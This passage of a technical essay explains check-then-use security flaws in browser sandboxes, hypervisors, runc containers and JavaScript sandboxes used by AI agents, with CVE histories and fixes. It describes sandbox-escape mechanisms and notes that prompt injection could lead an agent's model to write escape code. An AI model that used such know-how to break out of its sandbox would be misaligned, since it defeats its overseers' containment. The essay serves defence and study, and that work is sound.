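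Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have a separate one for its statistics. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so couldn't give one to the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control. They also gave what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks in a programming-language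 setting.

An ordinary Windows handle is a lot like a capability. It identifies a resource and carries rights to it, and when the broker copies one from a renderer, the renderer must already have it. But -2 is only a name, and Windows decides what it refers to by looking at who is asking. Reserved numbers therefore brought Hardy's problem back into a system that otherwise had much of the solution. (V8's pointer tables avoid this particular problem because any number an attacker writes can only select an entry in the table.)

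Sending an ordinary handle can also be unsafe. Firefox used to have the sending process copy the handle into the receiving process and then send the copy's number as plain data. jld pointed out in *IPC passing of Windows HANDLEs and macOS Mach ports is insecure* that a hostile process could send a guessed number instead, and the receiver would then use one of its own resources instead of the intended one. Mozilla fixed this flaw, CVE-2022-22750, in Firefox 96.

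jld suggested replacing the numbers with tokens that a process could not forge. For handles going from a sandboxed process to its parent, there was a simpler option: the process could send the number of its own handle, and the parent could extract a copy. The code that Juglaret repaired in 2025 worked this way. It was a sound solution to the guessing problem, since a guessed number could only refer to something the sender already had, but it depended on Windows always interpreting the number from the sender's side.

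### What Chrome and Firefox changed afterwards

On 22 April 2025, less than a month after Gough's patch, a researcher reported another sandbox escape in the same message-passing system. Kovacs's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that Google fixed it in May and paid $250,000, its maximum reward for a Chrome sandbox escape. Google called it a "very complex logic bug". According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025), the official description again attributes the bug to an "incorrect handle", although the cause was not necessarily another reserved number.

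In the conference talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)* ("ITW" stands for "in the wild"), Gough treats both flaws as logic bugs and says the later analysis and hardening improved security the most. Gough expects Chrome's developers to eventually fix all the memory-safety bugs, leaving only logic bugs. A memory-safe language would not have prevented the March flaw, because the flaw did not require the broker to access memory incorrectly. The broker made a valid request to Windows, but the result was not what its developers had expected.

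Bawa (2025), in *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*, reported that the team had fixed "some structural weaknesses" in how ipcz passes handles, as part of its response to a security bug from the previous quarter. Bawa wrote that the following quarter the team changed ipcz and related programming interfaces to make them harder to misuse.

Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows* now tells developers to reject all pseudo handles, not just -1, and to keep handles in a wrapper that rejects pseudo handles. Before using a handle supplied by another process, developers should check that it refers to a real object of the expected type. They should also represent a missing handle as null instead of -1, so that a failed attempt to open a file doesn't leave behind a value that Windows interprets as the current process.

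Firefox now accepts only the types of handle on an allowlist. According to tests in Mozilla's source code, it accepts handles to shared memory, pipes (channels for sending data between processes) and two kinds of object used to coordinate access to resources. It refuses handles to processes and threads, whether they arrive as reserved numbers or as real handles. Because Firefox checks the type of object that Windows finds, it would refuse even a reserved number that nobody had identified if that number led to a process or thread.

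## Hypervisors that checked a guest's value and then used a different one

Even a well-isolated virtual machine, or guest, has to ask the host for disk and network access. In several hypervisors, the host checked a value in one of these requests, then read it again and acted on the second reading. The guest could change the value between the two readings.

### How a guest reaches its devices

Emulation is the older way to give a guest a device. A program on the host imitates real hardware, such as an old network card, and the guest controls it with an ordinary driver. QEMU, an open-source emulator, does this for several hypervisors. Emulation works with unmodified operating systems, but it is slow.

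A faster option is a paravirtualized device, which exists only in virtual machines. Its driver has two halves, a frontend in the guest and a backend on the trusted side. They exchange requests through a ring buffer, a block of shared memory that they reuse in a circle. In Xen, an open-source hypervisor, the backends normally run in a privileged virtual machine that manages all the others, so a flaw in a backend can give a guest control of the whole computer. *Tracing Privileged Memory Accesses to Discover Software Vulnerabilities* (Wilhelm, 2015), a master's thesis, describes similar designs in Microsoft's Hyper-V and in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

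Shared memory is fast because it avoids copying. When two programs exchange a message through the kernel, the kernel has to copy it at least twice, once in and once out. With shared memory, the hypervisor gives both sides access to the same physical memory once, and from then on they read and write it directly.

However, the guest can still write to the shared memory while the host is reading it. Programs that share memory normally use locks to take turns, but locks only work if every program uses them. The hypervisor does not enforce them, so a malicious guest can ignore them.

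This makes a double fetch possible, in which the host reads a shared value once to check it and again to use it, and the value changes in between. In the notation of the first section, f(x) and g(x) are the contents of the same place in memory at those two moments. The same thing could happen if the paint shop took its orders on a whiteboard that customers could reach. The clerk could read "blue" and approve the order, and the customer could change it to "red" before the machine's operator looked, so the two employees would see different colors without either of them misreading the board.

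The problem is much older than modern hypervisors. Wilhelm quotes a warning in a 1976 report on operating-system security about a "timing window" between when a control program verifies a parameter and when it retrieves it from shared storage. Such flaws were still common decades later. *Bochspwn* (j00ru, 2013) describes a project that found around 50 of them in the Windows kernel by recording how it accessed memory that ordinary programs could change. The problem also affects file paths, which can change after a program checks them and before it uses them.

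### Xen and the compiler's second read

Wilhelm adapted this method to hypervisors by running one copy of Xen inside another. The outer copy blocked access to the memory that the inner copy's guests shared with their backends, so each attempt to use it interrupted the inner system. The outer copy recorded the address and the instruction, then let the inner system continue. An analysis program then searched the recording for addresses that privileged code had read more than once.

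Recording slowed devices that used shared memory heavily. It cut the speed of writing to a virtual disk from 77,100 kilobytes per second to 36. The method also misses any code that does not run during the recording, so Wilhelm used the devices in as many ways as possible.

The analysis produced 39 potential double fetches, most of them harmless. For example, Xen's network backend kept rereading one address to see whether new requests had arrived, and its console program reread some values but checked them each time. Three findings were new flaws, which Wilhelm reported to Xen's developers:

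- The PCI backend lets a guest use a physical device, such as a graphics card. Its source code chose what to do with a `switch` statement, which selects a branch according to a value, in this case a command number in shared memory. The compiler turned the statement into a jump table, a list of code locations indexed by the command number. The resulting machine code read the number once to check that it was within the table and again to choose an entry.
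- The Linux kernel's disk backend calculated a position and a length from two fields in shared memory before checking those fields. The check read them again, so it could approve different values from the ones the backend had already used.
- QEMU's disk code checked the number of segments in a request and then, according to the source, read that number again. But the compiler had reused the first reading, so the machine code on Wilhelm's system was safe. A different compiler, or different settings, could have made it unsafe.

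The PCI flaw was the most serious of the three and the hardest to see. Even a reviewer who knew that the command number was in shared memory could have read the source code without finding anything wrong.

The compiler could add the second read because C lets it assume, unless the programmer indicates otherwise, that nothing outside the running code will change an ordinary variable. Under that assumption, reading the variable once or twice gives the same result, so the compiler can choose whichever suits the machine code better. The assumption is false for memory that a guest can write to. Wilhelm found a very similar `switch` statement in another backend, for SCSI storage devices. The compiler had translated that one safely, but adding one more case might have been enough to make the translation unsafe.

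Xen Project's *paravirtualized drivers incautious about shared memory contents* (2015) announced the flaws on 17 December as XSA-155. They affected both ARM and x86 computers, and both Linux and NetBSD backends. A malicious guest administrator could crash the host or gain its privileges, and the only fix was to install the patches. In Insinuator's *Xen XSA 155* (2015), Wilhelm noted that the PCI flaw affected only guests with direct access to a physical PCI device, though cloud companies were increasingly renting out virtual machines with graphics cards.

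The main fix added an operation that copies a request from the shared ring into the backend's own memory, where the guest cannot reach it. The backend then checks and uses the copy. Beulich (2015) explained in *backends*, a version of the fix for an older Linux kernel, that the code had run its security check only on the first value it fetched.

Xen Project warned that a bug in some versions of GCC, a widely used C compiler, could make the copy ineffective if the data consisted entirely of bitfields, which pack several small values into one number. None of the Xen protocols that the patches covered used such data, but other companies' protocols might.

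### The same mistake in QEMU and KVM

XSA-155 did not cover every case. Eleven months later, Xen Project's *qemu incautious about shared ring processing* (2016) described another double fetch introduced by the compiler, in QEMU's handling of rings it shared with the hypervisor. Only QEMU and the hypervisor were meant to use this memory, but the guest could gain access to it. A member of Huawei's security test team discovered the flaw, numbered XSA-197.

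Only x86 guests that relied on the processor's virtualization features could exploit the flaw. A guest that exploited it could take over the QEMU process and, in many setups, the host as well. Some administrators ran QEMU in a stub domain, a small virtual machine that usually has no more privileges than the guest it serves, so taking over QEMU there usually gained the attacker no extra privileges.

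KVM's developers were still fixing double fetches in 2026. The affected code supports AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts a guest's memory to protect it from the host. But the guest must ask the host to change the status of memory pages, and it lists those changes in a buffer that both can access. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-63937* explains that a guest could modify this buffer after KVM checked it but before KVM used it.

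The repair in Christopherson's *KVM* (2026) reads the entries with `READ_ONCE()`, a Linux operation that prevents the compiler from repeating a read. Christopherson noted that guests are not supposed to touch the buffer while KVM is processing it, so the change matters only for guests that misbehave. The problem dates from Linux 6.11 and is fixed in versions 6.12.93, 6.18.35 and 7.0.12, according to *CVE-2026-63937* (2026) in OSV, a database of open-source flaws. The same versions fix a related flaw through which a malicious guest could corrupt the host kernel's memory (OSV, *CVE-2026-53360*, 2026). KVM's support for SEV also had a double fetch in 2023, which Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-4155* describes as a possible route from guest to host.

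KVM can also misread its own records. OSV's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) attributes a flaw to code that reused a record for one kind of memory page as if it were for another, because it did not compare their "roles". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* lists an escape from guest to host among the possible results. Linux versions with the fix include 6.12.95, 6.18.38 and 7.1.3.

### Queue settings that could change in Firecracker

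Firecracker is open-source software from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs many customers' workloads in separate virtual machines, or guests, on one computer. Its monitor, the host program that provides each guest's devices, is written mostly in Rust. On 7 April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced that a guest could make the monitor write outside the memory it was supposed to use.

Firecracker's devices follow virtio, a standard for paravirtualized devices that works across hypervisors. A virtio device exchanges requests with the guest through queues in shared memory. The guest configures each queue by writing settings such as its size and location to the device's registers, and then activates the device. Activation is a natural time for the monitor to check these settings, but in the affected versions the guest could still change them afterwards, so a check at that point could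 not be relied on.

An attacker needed root privileges inside the guest, meaning full control of its operating system. The attacker could then crash the monitor and might be able to run code on the host. According to AWS, running code there also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular configurations of snapshots (saved states of a virtual machine).

The flaw was in the PCI transport, a way of connecting devices that users had to turn on. The default method was unaffected but can be slower. The flaw was present in versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. AWS said none of its services were affected and thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) gives a severity of 8.7 out of 10 on the newer version of the standard scale and 7.5 on the older one. The public record at GCVE (2026) lists no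 exploitation.

NVD (2026) classes the flaw as both an out-of-bounds write and a division by zero. Ordinary Rust code would stop the program in either case before it damaged memory. But a monitor must also read and write the guest's memory at locations the guest chooses, and Rust's compiler cannot tell whether those locations are valid. Programmers put such operations in blocks marked "unsafe", where they are responsible for the checks the compiler cannot make.

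An unsafe block that relies on a device's setting can be correct when the monitor activates the device and wrong a moment later if the setting changes. Rust narrows the search for this kind of mistake, because reviewers can concentrate on the unsafe blocks and the values they depend on. If the programmer has thought of the rule that settings must not change once the device is active, Rust can also help enforce it. For example, the programmer can define one type for a device that the guest is still configuring and another for an active device, and give only the first type a way to change its settings.

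### Copying a request or freezing a setting

Wilhelm considered two general repairs for code like Xen's. One was to mark shared variables as `volatile`, a C keyword that makes the machine code read a variable as often as the source code does. This would have fixed the PCI backend, whose source read the command number only once. But it would have made QEMU's disk code worse, because the source read the number of segments again after the check and the compiler had been removing that extra read.

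Wilhelm preferred the other repair, which is to copy the data into private memory before checking it and use only the copy from then on. Copying gives up some of the speed of shared memory, but a request is usually small compared with the data it refers to. When a guest writes a large file to disk, for example, the backend can copy the request and leave the file's contents where they are, because it does not need to interpret them.

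Queue settings last much longer than a single request. A monitor can save its own copy of them at activation, or it can reject any later change. Either method would ensure that the monitor uses the settings it checked. AWS did not say in its bulletin how it changed the code.

Freezing is practical for device registers because the guest's writes to them go through the monitor, which can reject those writes. The host usually does not detect the guest's writes to ordinary shared memory. To freeze that memory, the host would have to revoke the guest's write permission before each check and restore it afterwards, which would remove much of the speed advantage.

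### Parsers that come with a proof

A private copy cannot change, but the host may still misinterpret it. Programmers often hand-write the code that reads network packets and device requests, and mistakes in it can remain for a long time. In 2019, Linux developers added a missing bounds check to a file whose code had been reading internet packet headers for about 20 years.

*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach, used in Hyper-V. A tool called EverParse3D takes a description of a data format and generates C code to check incoming data against it, along with a mathematical proof about that code.

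An engineer writes the description in a language called 3D, which resembles C's type definitions but can also express conditions. For example, this describes two numbers, the first of which must not exceed the second:

`UINT32 fst; UINT32 snd { fst <= snd };`

EverParse3D translates the description into F*, a programming language that can check proofs. The translated description defines a type (the set of valid values), a parser (a mathematical function from bytes to those values), and a validator (the step-by-step procedure that becomes C code). The main theorem is that, for every well-formed 3D description, the validator correctly implements the parser and the parser produces only values of the right type.

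The proof also guarantees that the generated code stays within the memory it may use, that its arithmetic does not overflow, and that it never reads the same byte of input twice. To prove the last property, Swamy and colleagues treat the input as a stream in which reading a byte uses up the permission to read it, so code that read a byte again would fail the proof. If a later check needs an earlier value, the validator keeps that value in the host's own memory.

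Reading each byte once is enough even if the guest keeps changing the data. Suppose a guest puts the numbers 3 and 8 in shared memory. The host reads and saves the 3, and then the guest replaces the 8 with a 1. The host reads the 1, compares it with the saved 3, and refuses the pair. If the guest had replaced both numbers with 20 and 30, the host would have accepted 3 and 30, a pair that was never in memory together. This does no harm, because the guest could have sent 3 and 30 to begin with. The host checks the same pair that it keeps, so f(x) and g(x) are equal.

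Microsoft uses the generated code in Hyper-V's virtual switch, which runs in the host's kernel and passes network traffic between guests and the outside world. Some packets arrive in shared memory, and the new code checks them and copies the necessary parts into the host's own memory in a single pass. By 2022, Swamy and colleagues had replaced the handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols. The tool generated more than 22,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of description, taking 82 seconds on a laptop. According to slides from a 2025 meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body, the verified code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V.

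Microsoft required the new parsers to add no more than 2% to the processor time per byte, and they met that limit. In some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code, because they avoided some of the copying it had done. Microsoft did not publish detailed measurements.

Fuzzing found no bugs in the new parsers. Several of Microsoft's existing fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their input, so the deeper code never ran. The team then began using the format descriptions to help the fuzzers generate valid messages.

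The guarantees do not cover the rest of the virtual switch, which could still mishandle a valid message. They also depend on the tools that check the proof and translate the code into C, and on the description being correct. *3DGen* (2024), which uses AI to help write such descriptions, points out that people still need to audit them. If an engineer misunderstands a protocol and describes it incorrectly, EverParse3D will prove that the code matches the incorrect description.

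After the proof, an ordinary compiler still has to turn the C code into machine code. In Xen's PCI backend, the compiler added the second read at this step. A proof about C code cannot by itself rule out such an added read, so the compiler must either be told not to repeat reads or be verified separately.

Later projects have extended the method to other kinds of data. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) notes that the earlier deployments mostly handled flat network formats, while newer tools also support nested data. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) puts the security policy into the format description, so the parser accepts only authorised requests. In the notation used here, the test P becomes part of the parser, and downstream code no longer has to check permission separately. That project handles web requests, which are text, so it needed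 an additional verified program to prepare them for EverParse's binary parsers.

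## Container runtimes and file names that pointed outside the container

Programs in a container make system calls directly to the host's kernel, whereas programs in a virtual machine use that machine's own kernel. Containers therefore start quickly and use little memory, but the container runtime has to set up each container's restricted view of the host correctly.

A container runtime is a program that sets up and starts containers. One of the most common is runc, a low-level tool that Docker, Podman, Kubernetes and others use. According to its documentation, runc needs a configuration file and a folder that will become the container's root file system. It can prepare the container first and start the container's program later, which gives other software time to set up things like the network.

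During this preparation, runc usually has full privileges on the host. In November 2025, its maintainers disclosed three flaws in which the kernel could resolve a path to a different file from the one runc was supposed to use.

### Why a path needs interpreting

A path such as `/dev/null` works like a set of directions to a file. The kernel begins at the top folder, finds `dev`, and looks for `null` inside it. Along the way it may reach a symbolic link, which is a small file that redirects it to another path, or a mount, which makes a file or folder from elsewhere appear at that location. Where the kernel ends up depends on the links and mounts in place at that moment.

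In the notation of the first section, x is the path, f(x) is the file runc expects at that path, and g(x) is the file the kernel reaches. Hypervisor developers fixed their double fetches by copying the guest's value into private memory, but copying a path would not help, because the path stays the same while the file it leads to can change. Suppose an order at the paint shop says "use the tin on the top shelf". The clerk sees a blue tin there and approves the order. Even if the clerk locks the order in a drawer, a customer can swap the tins before the machine's operator gets to the shelf.

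Aleksa Sarai, a runc maintainer, has spent years on this problem. Sarai's *Securing Path Resolution* goes through the obvious defences for a program opening `/foo/bar/shadow`. The program can set an option that makes Linux refuse if `shadow` is a symbolic link. That option does not cover `bar`, so the program might check the whole path first. But somebody could still replace `bar` with a link after the check, while the kernel is following the path.

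Someone could interfere with runc even though it does this work before the container's program starts. The files may come from a stranger's container image (the package of files a container starts from), and containers can share folders, so a program in one container may be changing files while runc prepares another.

Sarai (2026), in *Path Safety “in the Trenches”*, gives a partial list of 14 such flaws with CVE numbers from 2017 to 2025, including two of the three from November. The listed flaws affected runc, Docker, Kubernetes, Podman and NVIDIA's container software. In a conference abstract, Sarai (2025) says that many Unix programs unrelated to containers have had similar problems.

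### The three flaws of November 2025

All three flaws involve `/proc`, a folder whose "files" are a way to communicate with the kernel. Programs can read them to get information about running processes, or write to some of them to change kernel settings. Some of these settings affect the whole computer, so runc hides the dangerous files or makes them read-only.

CVE-2025-31133 was a flaw in how runc hides files. runc mounts `/dev/null`, a device that is always empty and discards anything written to it, over each file it hides. It used the container's own `/dev/null` and did not sufficiently check that this was the real device, according to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025). If the container's `/dev/null` was a link to a file in `/proc`, runc mounted that file instead and left it writable. The repaired version opens `/dev/null`, verifies that it is the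 real device, and uses the opened file for the mounts, according to the commit message in AlmaLinux's copy of the patch.

While working on the repair, the maintainers found a second problem. If `/dev/null` was missing, the kernel returned an error saying that a file did not exist. The error could refer to either `/dev/null` or the file being hidden, but runc's developers had considered only the second case, in which there is nothing to hide. runc therefore carried on and left the file uncovered. It now ignores the error only if the file to be hidden is the missing one.

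CVE-2025-52565 concerned the container's console, the terminal through which a user types commands. runc mounted whatever it found at a numbered path in `/dev/pts` as the console, without checking that it was the terminal runc had set up. The path could be a link to a sensitive file in `/proc` that runc had not yet hidden or write-protected. According to OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025), the fixed version gets the terminal directly from the kernel instead of looking it up by number. Sarai added the necessary feature to Linux in 2017, but runc's developers thought at the time that using it in runc would be impractical.

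In CVE-2025-52881, runc itself could write to the wrong file. It writes to `/proc` to change kernel settings for a container and to assign the container a security label. The label determines which rules apply to the container under AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux systems that restrict what programs can do. The path runc used was supposed to lead to the label's file, but it could lead to a different file in `/proc`. The write might then do nothing, leaving the container without its label, or it might affect the host.

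runc had a similar flaw in 2019, and its developers responded by checking that the destination was a genuine `/proc` file. As OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) explains, the wrong file in `/proc` would also pass this check. The maintainers knew about the gap and had even discussed it at conferences as future work, but someone reported the flaw before they had finished a fuller repair. runc now verifies that it has reached the exact file it wants.

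In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) rates each flaw 7.3 out of 10 but warns that the score would probably be much higher for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes. All three attacks relied on starting containers with custom mount settings, so a hostile program already running in an ordinary container could not have carried them out alone. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. The advisories' description of the mistake as a "fairly easy-to-make logic bug" seems fair, since several teams made it independently.

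Earlier versions of runc also had serious flaws. CVE-2019-5736 let a container overwrite runc's program file on the host through a special link in `/proc`. LWN describes a kernel change that was meant to close this route. In CVE-2024-21626, runc accidentally left a host folder open during setup, and the path to a container's working folder could lead to the host through it. LWN reports that version 1.1.12 fixed this flaw.

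### Opening a file once and keeping it

When a Linux program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that works much like a Windows handle. The descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if somebody moves it or replaces it with a link. runc can therefore resolve a path once, check what it has opened, and use the descriptor from then on. In the paint shop, the clerk would take the tin off the shelf, check its colour and hand that same tin to the operator.

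`/dev/null` is easy to check because Linux identifies each device by a pair of numbers, and the null device's pair is always the same. Syd, another sandbox, already made this check. According to a message archived by Openwall (2025), it opens `/dev/null` once at startup, without following symbolic links, and exits if it finds anything other than the null device.

runc also needs to stop the kernel from leaving the container's files while it resolves a path. Linux 5.6 introduced a system call for this, `openat2`, which lets a program set rules for the whole process. The manual page, *openat2(2)*, describes several options:

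- Treat a chosen folder as the top of the file system, so that a link to `/etc` leads to the `etc` inside that folder.
- Refuse any path that would leave the chosen folder.
- Refuse to cross from one mount to another.
- Refuse to follow symbolic links at all.

The first option was meant mainly for container runtimes, according to the original proposal in Linaro's mailing-list archive. Before it existed, runtimes had to work out in their own code where each link led, and the files could change in the meantime.

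Sarai explains in *how can we make procfs safe* that a runtime needs to reach one specific file in `/proc`, where the wrong file may be right next to the correct one. The policy P can be "inside the container" for most files, but for `/proc` it has to be "exactly this file". The 2026 talk describes a method in which the program checks that `/proc` itself is genuine, then opens the file without crossing any mounts. The program can also request a new private copy of `/proc` from the kernel, so that nothing a container has mounted over the usual one interferes. Sarai's library libpathrs handles these steps for other programs, and runc now uses a version of it.

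The November releases that made the repair contained more than 20 patches, and some of them caused new problems. If another process renames or mounts something while `openat2` is looking up a path, `openat2` may be unable to guarantee that the path stayed inside the folder. It then returns an error, and the program has to try again. runc initially gave up after 32 attempts and reported a possible attack, which sometimes stopped harmless containers from starting on busy servers. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3%, based on a laptop that was constantly renaming files on all 16 processor cores. After runc began retrying for longer, Sarai ran more than 50,000 tests without a failure.

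The private copy of `/proc` also caused a mismatch. AppArmor's rules refer to files by path, and in the private copy, the path to a network setting began with `/sys` instead of `/proc/sys`. `/sys` is also a different folder with its own rules, so in some nested containers AppArmor applied those rules and blocked runc from changing the setting. This was a nuisance for users, but at least the mistake denied access instead of granting it.

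Unlike a path, a descriptor can leak if a program fails to close it. In a message archived by Openwall (2024), Sarai noted that runc's switch to `openat2` had caused one of the leaked descriptors that made the 2024 flaw exploitable. A follow-up to the November repairs, runc 1.2.9, fixed several more leaks and added tests to detect them. Using descriptors instead of paths is still worthwhile, because a test can look for a leaked descriptor, whereas an unsafe path may work perfectly until somebody changes a link.

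In January 2026, Sarai listed a deeper audit of all the runc code that uses paths as remaining work. That June, Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, announced another flaw in such code. runc treated `/dev` in an image as an ordinary folder, but it could be a link to a folder on the host. runc might then delete a file with one particular name from that host folder or create a few links with fixed names in it. Sarai rated the flaw only 3.3 out of 10 because an attacker could do little with it. The flaw affected Podman and containerd users but not Docker users, because Docker adds a read-only layer that covers any such link. The repair again replaced paths with descriptors.

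### Limiting the damage with user namespaces

The maintainers also recommend user namespaces, a defence that works even if some unsafe paths have not been found. A user namespace gives a container its own set of user accounts, so the container's administrator, "root", is an ordinary user with few rights on the host. If the container gets access to a dangerous file in `/proc`, the kernel's permission check stops this user from writing to it.

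This would have blocked the most serious consequences of the first two November flaws, in which runc mounted the wrong file and the container then wrote to it. The third is different because runc did the writing with its own privileges, so for that flaw the advisory recommends "rootless" containers, in which runc runs as an ordinary user and cannot write to the dangerous files.

AppArmor and SELinux were less dependable. Of the first two attacks, Docker's standard AppArmor rules would have blocked only the first, and the standard SELinux rules only the second. The third flaw could remove a container's security label, so an attacker who combined it with either of the others could get around both systems.

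The advisories say most applications have "very little reason" not to use user namespaces. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace insecure by design, so they don't count escapes from such containers as security flaws. But according to Sarai's January talk, most people still don't use user namespaces.

### Check-then-use flaws in research on coding agents

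Coding agents have inherited these problems because many of their sandboxes use runc. According to Rashidi's survey, researchers have paid little attention to the gap between checking something and using it. The survey sorts its 39 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, into 17 categories by main subject. Six propose ways to control an agent's permissions, five propose ways to isolate it, six are benchmarks for escapes and other risky behaviour, and only two are mainly about check-then-use flaws.

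One of the two papers, *Mind the Gap*, tested agents on 66 tasks in which something might change between the agent's check and its action. Three defences together, including rewritten prompts and monitoring for changes, reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, which is still high for a security boundary. The other paper found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, which could plan an action on a web page and carry it out after the page had changed. runc's repair works better where it applies, because a program that has opened a file keeps using that same file. An agent has no equivalent protection against changes to a web page that someone else controls.

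There is more interest in the wider problem than the count of two suggests. Rashidi traces five of the 17 categories, which contain 14 of the papers, at least partly to the root cause "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". For example, an agent might keep a permission after finishing the subtask that required it, or a user might approve a plugin once and never review it again. Rashidi also says that a repaired flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536, has the same structure. In versions before 1.0.111, the agent could run a project's code before the user confirmed that they trusted the project.

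Rashidi checked each paper's title, authors and main claims against its abstract page but did not try to reproduce any results. The search mostly followed citations and was not exhaustive, so it may have missed work on check-then-use flaws.

The survey does not count how many agent products rely on containers alone. Anthropic uses containers for claude.ai and a virtual machine for Cowork, so practice varies even within one company. It is also hard to say how much protection a permission system adds to a container, because none of the survey's papers on isolation and access control compared the two defences on a shared benchmark.

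## JavaScript sandboxes for agents that passed live host objects inside

Some agent products run the model's code in a language-level sandbox in the same process as the agent harness, instead of in a container. The sandbox has to control every object that passes between the code and the harness. Two such JavaScript sandboxes, the older vm2 and enclave-vm, which was designed for AI agents, have let the host's own objects through.

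### Why the model's code runs inside the host's process

Suppose a user asks an agent which of 200 customers have unpaid invoices. The model could call an invoice tool 200 times and read every result, but it would finish faster by writing a short program that calls the tool in a loop and returns only the names.

The tools are usually functions in the harness. If the harness runs on Node.js, which uses V8 to run JavaScript outside a browser, a model's program in the same process can call the tools directly. A program in a container would have to send a message for each call and wait for the reply. vm2's documentation rates containers and virtual machines as slow and a separate process as medium speed. It lists fast communication and close integration with the host's objects as reasons to stay in one process.

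The drawback is that all code in a process shares the same memory and privileges. The operating system cannot distinguish the model's program from the harness, so the sandbox has to protect the host's files and passwords by limiting which objects the program can reach.

### Copies and live objects

Suppose a weather tool returns an object containing the city Oslo and the temperature 4. The host could write it as JSON and let the sandbox build its own object from the text. The sandbox would then have a copy that contains only data.

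A JavaScript object normally has a link to a prototype, another object from which it inherits methods, such as the one that converts it to text. The prototype belongs to the environment that made the object, and links to other objects there. Sandboxed code that holds a live host object may be able to follow these links to the host's built-in functions, some of which can run new code with the host's privileges.

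When an agent's code needs a value from the host program, a JavaScript sandbox can pass in a copy of the data, such as a JSON string. A live host object would supply the same value, but it stays connected to the host, and the code may be able to use that connection to escape the sandbox.

In the notation of the first section, x is the object, f(x) is what the host's developers think they are passing in, and g(x) is everything the sandboxed code can do with it. The policy lets the program receive a temperature but not use the host's built-in functions.

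vm2 tries to solve this with proxies. A JavaScript proxy stands in for another object and runs a function of the programmer's choosing whenever code reads, changes or calls that object. When a host object crosses into the sandbox, vm2 is supposed to keep the original and hand over a proxy that blocks the dangerous links.

The proxy also has to behave like the original, or ordinary programs would break. *JS Sandbox Fundamentals* (cmdresearch) describes how vm2 makes one. vm2 first looks for an existing proxy, so that the same object always gets the same one. If there is none, it goes through the object's prototypes and looks each one up in a table that pairs the host's built-in prototypes with the sandbox's. A host list, for example, gets a proxy that looks like a list made in the sandbox.

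Every value that enters the sandbox, by any route, needs a proxy unless it is a number or a string. Numbers and strings don't need one because JavaScript looks up their methods in the environment of the code that uses them.

### The error object in enclave-vm

enclave-vm missed one of these routes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22686 Detail*, published on 13 January 2026, sandboxed code received the host's own error object whenever a tool call failed. The code could follow that object's links back to the host's environment and run anything there, with access to files, the network and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords.

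The host treated the error as a report that something had gone wrong. The model's program needed only that report, which could have been a line of text giving the error's type and message.

OSV's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 10.0, the maximum. The score is based on an attacker working over a network without an account or a user's help. With an agent, the attacker might not need to submit code, because prompt injection could lead the model to write it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.7.0.

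### Why developers overlook errors

Developers who write tools mostly think about what a tool returns when it works. They choose that value, and their tests check it. But Node or a library may create an error they never considered.

When a JavaScript function fails, it "throws" an error, which passes from function to function until some code catches it. A sandbox can wrap every returned value correctly and still let a thrown error through unwrapped. Ordinary programs seldom test how a sandbox handles thrown errors, but hostile code can make a tool fail on purpose.

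vm2 has had the same trouble for years. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists error-handling flaws under 2022, 2023 and 2026. In one from 2023, the function that made errors safe to pass into the sandbox could itself throw an unsafe host error.

A vm2 flaw from August 2026 arose from a newer feature of JavaScript. Since 2022, the language standard has let an error carry a "cause", which can be another error or any other object. vm2 already cleaned the errors inside two kinds of compound error, but it did not clean causes, contrary to its documentation. If the host gave the sandbox a function whose errors had a host object as their cause, sandboxed code could escape. OSV's *GHSA-m283-3h24-438v* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10. vm2's developer added the missing step, but GitLab's list includes two later advisories about ways around it.

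### vm2's end and return

Patrik Simek started vm2 in about 2014 to run untrusted code in Node without the overhead of a separate process. He ended the project in mid-2023 because of an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", according to the announcement in vm2's discussion *Discontinued*.

SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab, a research group in South Korea, had reported the problem on 23 May. XmiliaH, who had maintained vm2 for four years, could not fix it without changing the whole approach to sandboxing. Lee and the maintainers agreed to wait 28 days before publishing a demonstration, to give users time to switch to an alternative.

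XmiliaH explained that Node had begun intercepting some of the calls made by sandboxed code. The arguments of those calls reached Node's own JavaScript without passing through vm2's proxies. A change in Node could therefore open a route into the host even if vm2 had not changed.

Many users stayed with vm2, which averaged about 1.5 million downloads a week over the year to mid-2026, according to Snyk's *vm2*. Simek resumed development in late October 2025 under the title "Resurrection", according to heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, which found no stated reason for the return.

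The first critical flaw after that came in January 2026. heise reports that vm2 handled promises (placeholders for results that will arrive later) in two places but filtered the results in only one. A short fix added the same filter to the other. OSV's *CVE-2026-47208* (2026) records another escape involving promises in June, with a severity of 10.0.

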